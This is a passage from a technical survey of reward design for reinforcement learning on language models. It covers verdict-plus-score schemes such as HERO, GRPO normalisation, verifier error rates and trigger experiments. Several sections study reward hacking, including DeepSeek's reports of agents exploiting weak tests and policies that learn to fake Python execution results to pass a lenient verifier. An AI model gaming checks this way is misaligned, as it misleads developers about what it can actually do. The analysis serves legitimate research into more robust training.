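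For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) specifies a "rule-based outcome reward", together with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, where no rule-based check exists, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that assesses each response against a rubric written for that prompt. The software-engineering tasks came from GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them. DeepSeek kept a task only if the real fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. It used 24,667 tasks for coding agents, a big change from R1.

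*DeepSeek-V4* keeps this division, with the policy itself as the judge, and uses reinforcement learning to improve its judging as well as its answers. (The term "reward model" is not a reliable guide in these reports, since *DeepSeek-R1* also refers to a "rule-based reward model".)

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1, but for Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, it adopted the data and reward method of its DeepSeekMath-V2 project, in which a trained language model grades the proofs. DeepSeek has therefore settled on raw verdicts for short answers and testable code, and on learned judges for written proofs and open-ended work.

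By September 2026 DeepSeek was also using language models to build and inspect the verifiers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent designs a coding task and its evaluation criteria, and another sets up the environment and test code. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspector reviews their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the task description and the evaluation, and openings for reward hacking. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes the task and the checks start again. DeepSeek also re-audits tasks when it reuses them in new training runs, because new attempts may expose flaws that earlier ones did not. It attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and environments.

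This arrangement uses what a model has learned about code to improve the tests, without using that model's ratings as the reward. The policy may still exploit a weak test that the inspector misses, but it gets no reward merely for writing code that the inspector would rate highly. DeepSeek still reports frequent reward hacking attempts during training, which it tries to contain by restricting what the agents can access.

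## The case for a learned score that the verdict keeps within limits

Some developers train the policy on both signals but give the verdict priority. An output that passes always earns more than one that fails, and the learned score only separates outputs with the same verdict. They hope to keep the verifier's reliability while still giving the policy something to learn from when every output in a group passes or every one fails.

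Simply adding the two signals can let the reward model's score outweigh the verdict, because the verdict is 0 or 1 and the raw score can be any number. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains language models for architectural design, combined a reward model's score with automatic checks of geometry and function. Without rescaling, the policy reached a learned score of about 29 but a geometric correctness of only 0.38 out of 1. With moderate rescaling, it did well on the checks.

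### Qwen2.5-Math

Alibaba's Qwen team used an early design of this kind for its mathematics models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give the reward as

r = σ(0.5 z) + (v − 1)

where z is the reward model's raw score, v the verdict and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A passing solution earns between 0 and 1 and a failing one between −1 and 0, so every pass beats every fail whatever the reward model outputs.

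The Qwen team trained this reward model on verdicts, whereas the Tülu team had tried a general one. The Qwen team sampled six solutions to each of 618,000 problems, labelled them by their final answers, dropped the problems where all six got the same label, and trained on the remaining pass-fail pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The formula ranks every pass above every fail, but a policy that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. A pass with a raw score of −4 earns 0.12, a pass with +4 earns 0.88, and a fail with +4 earns −0.12. A policy that always passes with solutions scored −4 therefore averages 0.12, while one that passes only 30% of the time but always writes solutions scored +4 averages 0.18. Maximising the average reward would favour the second policy. The example is extreme, because a model fitted to verdicts should rarely score correct solutions so low, but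 a policy that learns to write solutions the reward model scores highly could move in this direction.

Another difficulty is that the level of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. If the scores for one problem lie around 10, σ is almost flat there, and raw scores of 10 and 12 give 0.993 and 0.998. On another problem, raw scores of −1 and 1, which are also 2 apart, give 0.38 and 0.62. The grading is then much stronger on the second problem for no good reason.

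Yang and colleagues don't report a training run that used the verdict alone, so we can't tell how much the learned score contributed. At least initially, the score must have worked almost entirely within groups that contained both right and wrong solutions. The team kept only problems on which two to five of eight trial solutions were right, then sampled 32 solutions per problem in training. At a pass rate of 25%, all 32 fail in about one group in 10,000. The score was still informative after training. Picking the highest-scored of eight solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on English benchmarks from 62.9% to 68.9%, while a majority vote reached 66.2%.

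### HERO

Researchers at Meta studied a tighter design in more detail. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call it HERO, for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization. It splits each group by verdict and rescales the raw scores within each part:

failing outputs: r = −α + 2α (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min + ε)

passing outputs: r = (1 − β) + 2β (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min + ε)

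Here z_min and z_max are the lowest and highest scores among outputs for the same prompt with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Failing outputs earn between −α and α, and passing outputs between 1 − β and 1 + β. The best failure can earn α and the worst pass 1 − β, so every pass beats every fail as long as

α + β < 1

Tao and colleagues allow α and β to be as large as 1, which doesn't guarantee that every pass outscores every failure. At α = β = 0.6, the best failure would earn 0.6 and the worst pass 0.4. The values they used are far too small for such an overlap: 0.05 for training on easily checked problems, and 0.1 for training on hard-to-check or mixed problems. Such narrow ranges also protect the pass rate much better than the Qwen formula does. At 0.05, if the grades were fixed, a policy could gain reward by trading passes for higher grades only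 while its pass rate stayed at or above 90%.

Only a score's position between the minimum and maximum counts, so the arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores has no effect. But the absolute size of the differences is also lost, so two failures scored 5.00 and 5.01 end up as far apart as two scored −5 and 5.

HERO's second component puts some of this information back. It multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight

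w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(d − d̄)))

where d is the standard deviation of the prompt's raw scores and d̄ its running average over prompts. A prompt on which the reward model sees large differences gets a weight near w_max, and one on which it sees hardly any gets less. The paper's main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 with k = 5, while its appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with k = 6 for the experiments.

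The earlier example of eight programs shows how much the limits restrain the score. A and B are correct, C is wrong but passes, and D to H fail. The reward model gives A and B a 95% chance of passing, C 40% and the others 5%. The table shows the GRPO advantages. The score-alone column uses these probabilities as rewards, while the Qwen2.5-Math and HERO columns use their log-odds as the raw score z.

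| Programs | Correct labels | Verdict alone | Score alone | Qwen2.5-Math | HERO, α = β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +1.73 | +1.29 | +1.65 | +1.44 | +1.35 |
| C | −0.58 | +1.29 | +0.21 | +0.95 | +1.16 |
| D to H | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The reward model's score largely identifies C as wrong, but HERO barely uses it, and C still gets 90% of the reinforcement it got from the verdict. The limits that stop an inaccurate score from overruling a correct verdict also stop an accurate score from overruling a wrong one. HERO therefore offers little protection against false positives, which DeepSeek worried about in 2024 in the case of test suites with limited coverage. It suits verifiers that rarely accept wrong outputs but reject many correct ones, as answer checkers tend to do. Even with these verifiers, it only partly corrects the error, because a correct answer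 that the checker rejects can rank above the other failures but never above a pass.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it with GRPO in groups of eight. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM. They used each reward signal in separate runs on 2,000 easily checked problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, and an even mixture of the two. They tested the resulting models on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with hard-to-check answers. For the latter two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The starting model averaged 48.2% on the four easily checked benchmarks and 47.1% on the other two.

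| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | score alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | verdict alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | score alone | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | verdict alone | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | score alone | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | verdict alone | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

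HERO had the best average result in all three settings. Its lead over the verdict alone was largest where the checker gave little usable signal. Training on hard-to-check problems with the verdict alone left the policy slightly worse on the easily checked tests than it was before, while training with HERO improved it by almost nine points. Most of that gain came from the learned score, since training on the score alone ended only 1.7 points behind HERO. The "hard-to-check" set presumably also includes problems that were merely hard to solve, because the team chose problems on which a model's sampled answer had failed the checker.

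Part of HERO's lead on the hard-to-check tests comes from the weakness of the rule-based checker it was compared with. When the team replaced that checker with yes-or-no verdicts from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on easily checked problems produced a score of 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based checker and 66.3% for HERO. The better pass/fail judge therefore closes more than half of the nine-point gap. On the easily checked tests, the language-model judge made no difference (58.1%), and HERO kept its lead of about four points.

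HERO's lead on easily checked tests is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The results have no error bars, and the averages over eight seeds seem to cover repeated sampling from a trained policy, not repeated training. The conference version of *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2026) adds validation curves on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The HERO run begins at 72.8% and the verdict run at 69.2%, although both started from the same model. By step 300 they reach 84.2% and 80.2%, so the gap grows only from 3.6 to 4.0 points. The averages over eight samples are more reliable, and they show HERO 3.1 points ahead on MATH500.

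The range also matters. After mixed training, HERO averaged 58.8% on the easily checked tests with a range of 0.1 but 56.4% with 0.05, which is level with the verdict alone. The main results use the best of the three ranges tried for each type of training, and the comparison appears to use the same tests.

Results were similar for a second policy, OctoThinker-8B, though the percentages were lower. After training on easily checked problems, HERO reached 40.1% on the easily checked tests, compared with 38.1% for the score alone and 37.6% for the verdict alone. On one of the two hard-to-check tests, however, HERO did worse than the verdict alone, 28.4% against 31.6%.

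### Which part of the design helps

In an ablation on easily checked problems, Tao and colleagues enabled the grading separately for passes and failures. The right-hand column covers only HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 hard-to-check problems.

| Outputs graded by the score | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| failures only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
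| both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Grading failures helped about twice as much as grading passes. One possible reason is that failures vary more in quality, from near misses to nonsense, and on hard problems most uniform groups consist of failures. Another is that failures include correct answers that the checker rejected, which can still receive higher scores.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, made the opposite choice. Their reward model rates how concise a solution is, and the rating counts only if the answer is correct:

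r = v [1 + a c (s + q)]

Here v is the verdict, c is the conciseness score, the constant a sets the influence of c, s shrinks as training proceeds, and q is larger on problems that are easy for the policy. A wrong answer earns zero however concise it is, so groups in which every answer fails still give no training signal. This is sensible for a conciseness score, because a short wrong answer is no closer to being right than a long one. Compared with GRPO on the verdict alone, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.1% and shortened its responses by 19.9%. Several earlier methods that added a length reward to the verdict had led to collapse, in some cases with policies that recited answers without reasoning.

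A larger reward model brought no clear gain in HERO. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the average on easily checked tests from 62.0% to 62.8% but lowered the result on HardVerify-Math from 73.2% to 71.4%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the way HERO combines the signals. The larger model may also be no better than the smaller one at ranking failures, but they did not measure this.

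A weighted sum of the verdict and the learned score reached between 55.9% and 58.7% on easily checked tests, depending on the weights. The verdict alone does about as well, so the limits seem to matter.

In robotics, a similar comparison found no benefit from the learned reward. *CriticHack* (2026) multiplied a learned visual reward by a verifier's estimated probability that the task had succeeded. On a drawer task, two runs with this product succeeded 56 and 52 times out of 64, and two runs with the verifier alone succeeded 55 and 53 times. The verifier's signal was already graded, though, because it gave a probability rather than a pass/fail verdict.

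### Which checker was the baseline

HERO's lead over the verdict depends on how good the verdict was, and Tao and colleagues contradict themselves about which checker supplied it. They had tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward, from the training framework verl | 10.1% | 0.3% |
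| math_verify, from verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library | 38.6% | 1.6% |

The results tables list verl's math_verify as the baseline, but the description of the baselines lists the "library" version, and according to the appendix, the experiments used the Hugging Face library. The conference version has the same contradiction. The baseline is more likely to be verl's version because the tables are the most direct evidence, but the paper leaves this unclear.

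If the library was the baseline, the verdict run trained with a checker that rejected three in five correct answers of this kind, even though one that rejected one in three was available. In that case, switching checkers might remove some of HERO's advantage. The choice of checker should matter less on the easily checked training problems, which the team selected with verl's checker, but the two programs may disagree there too.

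### When every output fails

HERO's narrow ranges should keep the learned score's influence small, but this depends on whether the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all eight outputs for a prompt fail, their raw scores are evenly spaced, and α = 0.05. HERO's rewards then run from −0.05 to +0.05, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.033. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the top output an advantage of about 1.53. With α = 0.2, the top reward and the standard deviation are both four times as large, so the advantage is still about 1.53.

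| Group | Top advantage, divided | Top advantage, not divided |
|---|---|---|
| eight fails, α = 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| eight fails, α = 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| four passes and four fails, verdict alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give the best of eight wrong answers more reinforcement than a correct answer gets in an evenly split group. If one failure scores far above seven that are tied, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The constant that implementations add to the denominator, such as 10⁻⁶ in *Residual Advantage* (2026), is far too small to prevent this. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores.

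The prompt weight fares no better. Multiplying every reward in a group by w also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by w, so

(w rᵢ − w μ) / (w s) = (rᵢ − μ) / s

and the weight cancels.

In mixed groups, the ranges limit the learned score's influence even after division by the standard deviation, because the gap between passes and fails accounts for most of that deviation. With four passes, four fails and α = β = 0.05, the passes get advantages between 0.90 and 1.10. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to design analog circuits, treats this narrow spread as a fault. It normalises validity and measured performance separately before adding them, which gives the performance grades much more influence. This is reasonable when a circuit simulator measures performance, but riskier when a reward model estimates it.

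Tao and colleagues list the group size, learning rate and clipping limits, but do not say whether they divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the original GRPO and many implementations do so by default. If HERO did too, the weight in its published formula had no effect, and the reported benefit of weighting (from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked tests, and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math) was chance. If it did not, the weight worked and the score's influence stayed small in uniform groups. The code may also have applied the weight after dividing, since the paper calls the step "advantage reweighting". The weight would then have worked, but the range would not have limited the score in uniform groups. The choice affects what the experiment tested, because with the division, a group in which every output fails is in effect trained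 on the learned score alone.

Other experiments suggest not dividing by the group's standard deviation when rewards are graded. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained on a learned score with and without the division, and the text was better and more varied without it. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a reason. In groups of eight with pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be much closer to zero. One of the paper's runs with fractional rewards and the division diverged after about 850 steps, but this is a worst case, since a run on another model with a control on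 output length was stable. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise, because it sets a common scale without magnifying small differences within a single group.

### Learned baselines and critics

A developer can also use a learned predictor without changing what the policy is trained to achieve. The simplest way is to subtract its prediction from the verdict as a baseline. Let b(x) be a prediction of the pass rate on prompt x. Subtracting b(x) from every reward changes the expected update by −b(x) times

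Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum's gradient is zero and the baseline doesn't change the average update. This holds even if the prediction is badly wrong, but a good prediction makes the updates less noisy.

GRPO's group average does the same job without a learned model. The average includes each output's own reward, so it isn't independent of that output, but this only shrinks the update. In a group of eight, rᵢ − μ is 7/8 of the difference between rᵢ and the average of the other seven. Bay and Yearick therefore attribute GRPO's change of objective to dividing by the standard deviation, not to the baseline.

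A critic can predict the chance of passing at every token. If V(sₜ) is its prediction given the text before token t, the token's advantage is v − V(sₜ). Suppose the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8, then falls to 0.1, and the solution fails (v = 0). The token written at the high point gets −0.8, and those written after the fall get only −0.1. Most of the blame therefore goes to the point where a promising solution went wrong. This is the third kind of smoothing, spreading credit over steps. The target stays the same because V(sₜ) doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next.

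This guarantee covers PPO at λ = 1 but not at lower values. It also doesn't cover the critic in *CodeRL*, whose scores multiplied the update instead of being subtracted from the reward. An outcome reward model's score for the finished output can't serve as a baseline either, because it depends on the output. Subtracting it would reward solutions for doing better than the reward model predicted.

A learned baseline also gives the policy a training signal when a whole group fails. If the critic predicted a 20% pass rate, all eight outputs get an advantage of −0.2, so none of the failures is reinforced, unlike in HERO, and probability moves towards solutions the policy hasn't sampled.

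### Potential-based shaping

Another method adds rewards along the way that cancel by the end. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the potential Φ is any function of the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Pan and colleagues describe text generation as a process in which each token leads to exactly one next state and the objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards, so γ = 1. Over a solution with T steps, the added rewards are

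[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel in the sum. If Φ is zero once the solution is finished, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt.

For example, suppose the potential is 0.3 at the prompt and is set to 0 when a solution ends. One solution's potential rises to 0.5 and then 0.8 before the solution ends and passes. Its added rewards are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.8, so with the verdict of 1 its total is 0.7. Another solution's potential falls to 0.2 and then 0.1 before the solution ends and fails. Its added rewards are −0.1 at each of the three steps, so with the verdict of 0 its total is −0.3. The totals differ by 1, just as the verdicts do. A policy that learns to write impressive but useless steps gains nothing overall, because the final step subtracts any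 potential those steps added.

The cancellation depends on several conditions:

- The final potential must be the same for every output. If a developer uses the reward model's score of the finished solution there, the total becomes the verdict plus that score, and the policy has a reason to exploit the score again.
- The potential may depend only on the state, and the shaping must use the same discount as the objective.
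- The developer must keep every term. Clipping the negative differences, or normalising step rewards separately as *DeepSeekMath* does, leaves a remainder that the policy can collect.
- The algorithm must credit each token with all the rewards that follow it. Counting only the next few rewards would let a policy profit from raising the potential before the bill arrives.

When these conditions hold and γ = 1, shaping is equivalent to a baseline. The rewards from token t onwards add up to v − Φ(sₜ), which is the critic's advantage with Φ in place of V. In standard GRPO, which gives every token the advantage of the whole output, shaping has no effect because it adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every reward in the group, and subtracting the group's average removes that constant.

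Baselines and shaping are therefore safer than HERO against errors in the learned model. But they can't correct errors in the verdict, so program C remains as good a training target as A or B.

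## How often verifiers are wrong and what their errors do to training

Correcting a verifier's verdicts with a learned score is worthwhile only if some verdicts are wrong and those errors harm the policy. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey collects most of the published error rates, conclude that whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its general type. Answer checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers and unit tests by accepting wrong programs, but both have exceptions.

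### Measured error rates

Rule-based answer checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that at least 99% of the answers such checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. (This is a share of rejections, so it is not a false-negative rate.)

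Many of these rejections come from formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four checker configurations on rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. Gupta and Joshi report that the best configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the worst accepted 53.8%. When whitespace changed, two configurations of one library rejected 50.0% and 37.2% of equivalent answers, while a simple string-cleaning checker rejected 4.4%. With square roots, the string-cleaning checker rejected 35.1% and one of the library configurations rejected 0.2%. The off-by-one error mentioned earlier comes from a tolerance of 0.01%, which lets the checker treat 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

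Learned judges vary more, as three verifiers for mathematics show:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Gupta and Joshi take the first two rows from Cai and colleagues (2025), who measured both verifiers on MATH-500. The figures for AceMath-7B-RM, given earlier, come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The wrong answers in that paper were artificial corruptions of other answers, which may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes, so the 2.0% may be too low.

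Most published figures for unit tests don't measure the false-positive rate. Rajan (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, had an attacker search repeatedly for wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. The attacker found at least one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, but the share of wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

The survey's figure for MBPP, 15.30%, is also easy to misread. Zhang defines leakiness as the share of passing programs that fail the extended tests, so the figure appears to be a share of passes, whereas calculating J requires a share of wrong programs. Two other figures in Zhang's paper allow a rough estimate of that share. In the main experiment, 82.4% of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones, and 50.0% of all programs passed both. So 60.6% passed the original tests, and 10.7% passed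 only those. This second group is about 21% of the programs that failed at least one set of tests, and the same calculation gives about 13% for each of the two other models Zhang trained. All three estimates are probably too high, because when Zhang inspected the main model's false positives, only 47.6% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extended tests were faulty.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan found that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Proof checkers almost never wrongly accept or reject a proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

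A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong outputs but only 17% of a strong one's. An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end of training.

### Youden's J and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a simple rule for how such errors affect GRPO. They assume that every correct output passes with the same probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong output with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR). If a share a of the policy's outputs are correct, the pass rate q and the standard deviation s of the verdicts are

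q = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

s = √(q(1 − q))

In a large group, an output with verdict r has the advantage (r − q)/s. A correct output passes with probability TPR, so its average advantage is (TPR − q)/s, and a wrong output's is (FPR − q)/s. Subtracting one from the other removes q:

average advantage if correct − average advantage if wrong = (TPR − FPR)/s = J/s

To see what this gap does to the policy, suppose a single parameter z controls the share of correct outputs, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A correct output pushes z by (1 − a) times its advantage, and a wrong one by −a times its advantage. Correct outputs make up a share a of the total, so the average push is a(1 − a) J/s. The share a itself responds to z at the rate a(1 − a). Multiplying the two, with η as the learning rate, gives

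da/dt = η (J/s) [a(1 − a)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so accuracy rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and falls if J is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps in groups of eight, without a drift penalty, and ran each setting five times. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

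| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether the policy improved or got worse, and even a slightly negative J destroyed it. The two runs with J = 0.3 still ended 1.4 points apart, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction that errors die out faster late in training if the verifier rejects no correct outputs. But that prediction favours the verifier with false positives, which did worse.

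The formula J/s offers a better explanation, because s differs between the two. If 12.8% of outputs are correct, the verifier with 70% false positives passes 74% of everything, which makes s = 0.44 and the gap 0.68. The one with 70% false negatives passes only 4%, which makes s = 0.19 and the gap 1.56. This exaggerates the difference, because with so few passes most groups of eight are uniform. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives gaps of 0.60 and 0.75, which still favours the verifier with false negatives. (Both calculations treat all problems as equally hard.)

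### How much random noise training tolerates

Rad and colleagues conclude that a verifier's errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free verifier. Their runs were too short to confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place, and the conclusion also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to the starting model.

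El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random noise then leads to strictly lower final accuracy. In their analysis, each round of training changes the success rate on a prompt to

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − P₀)/P₀) · e^(−J/(βs)))

where P₀ is the starting model's success rate, β the strength of the penalty and s the standard deviation under the previous policy. Take a prompt that the starting model solves 20% of the time. With a strong penalty of β = 0.5, repeated training with exact verdicts takes the success rate to nearly 100%, but with 25% errors each way it stops at about 65%. With β = 0.04, the noisy run also ends so close to 100% that the difference doesn't matter. So "strictly lower" can mean a third of the final accuracy or nothing anyone could measure. In their experiments, which used a penalty and a fixed training budget, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, according to Gupta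 and Joshi.

The tolerance for noise also depends on which verdicts flip together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results in a group together with probability p. Up to p = 20%, the average validation reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run, though the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30%, the reward was about 2 points lower. Zhang cites the paper as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise, and Gupta and Joshi give a similar figure, but the paper's current version claims no general threshold.

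Inverting a whole group is the mildest kind of noise. It reverses every advantage exactly, so if it happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 20%, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Flipping the results of individual outputs scrambles the order within a group, which does more harm. At p = 10%, the best validation reward fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when whole groups were inverted, to 0.864 when individual outputs were flipped, and to 0.854 when single test results were flipped. Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern.

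Models also differ in how much noise they withstand. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards of 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Why J cannot choose between tests and a score

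Suppose a developer must choose between two verifiers. A test suite accepts 17% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones, like the five-test suite in the earlier example, so J = 0.83. A learned score with a pass threshold accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J = 0.80. The tests look slightly better, but the gap J/s depends on how hard the problem is:

| Share of outputs that are correct | Gap with the tests | Gap with the thresholded score |
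|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 3.01 | 2.08 |

On hard problems the score gives a stronger signal than the tests, because most outputs are wrong and the score accepts fewer of the wrong ones. In groups of eight, its lead at 2% shrinks to 1.83 against 1.77. On easy problems the tests do better, because they don't reject correct programs. A developer with mostly hard problems might therefore prefer the score, even though its J is lower.

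More importantly, J doesn't show whether the policy can learn to produce the errors. Suppose the score accepts any program with confident comments, and 10% of wrong programs happen to have them. Once the policy adds such comments to every program, wrong and correct programs pass equally often and J falls from 0.80 to zero. The same would happen to the tests if the 17% of wrong programs they accept all shared one bug that no test covers. If those programs instead pass by luck that varies from problem to problem, the policy has no such habit to learn, but the initial J is the same.

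J measures only the pass/fail verdict produced by applying a threshold to the score. A developer who trains on the graded score uses information, both good and bad, that J does not measure.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested how much the kind of verifier error matters, using sums of decimal numbers with known answers. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with verifiers built to make different kinds of errors. They distinguish three bad outcomes: delay, where the policy learns more slowly but ends close to the result with an error-free verifier; plateau, where it stops improving too early; and collapse, where its accuracy falls. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table shows their accuracy after training.

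| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
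| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last row contradicts the idea that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its J could not fall below zero, and the theory predicts no learning at worst. Instead, the policy lost nearly all of its ability. The theory gives every wrong output the same chance of passing and leaves out what the outputs have in common. Rewarding the word "python" taught the models to write Python-like code and make up the result of running it, which replaced the arithmetic that had produced correct answers. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because the models could open with the word and still calculate properly.

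To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, under correct labels, of the outputs that contain the trigger. If it is negative, those outputs are worse than the average for the same problem. They then trained 51 more policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

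| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one led to collapse. The rarer one became less frequent during training, and the policy learned to calculate correctly without it. Measuring the verifier's error rate would not have distinguished these cases. Measuring conditional advantage requires correct labels, which a developer with a faulty verifier usually lacks.

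Two further experiments had the opposite results to what the verifiers' error rates would suggest. In one, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final policy worse, probably because the verifier now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. In the other, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its J was near zero at the start. Qwen avoided these false negatives by learning to answer in Chinese, and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can adapt in the same way to an answer checker that rejects a certain format.

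When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was delayed for a long time but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the result was close to clean training. A learned score may therefore not need to catch every instance of an exploitable error. It might be enough to lower the average reward for that error, though nobody has tested this.

### Leaky tests and wrong labels

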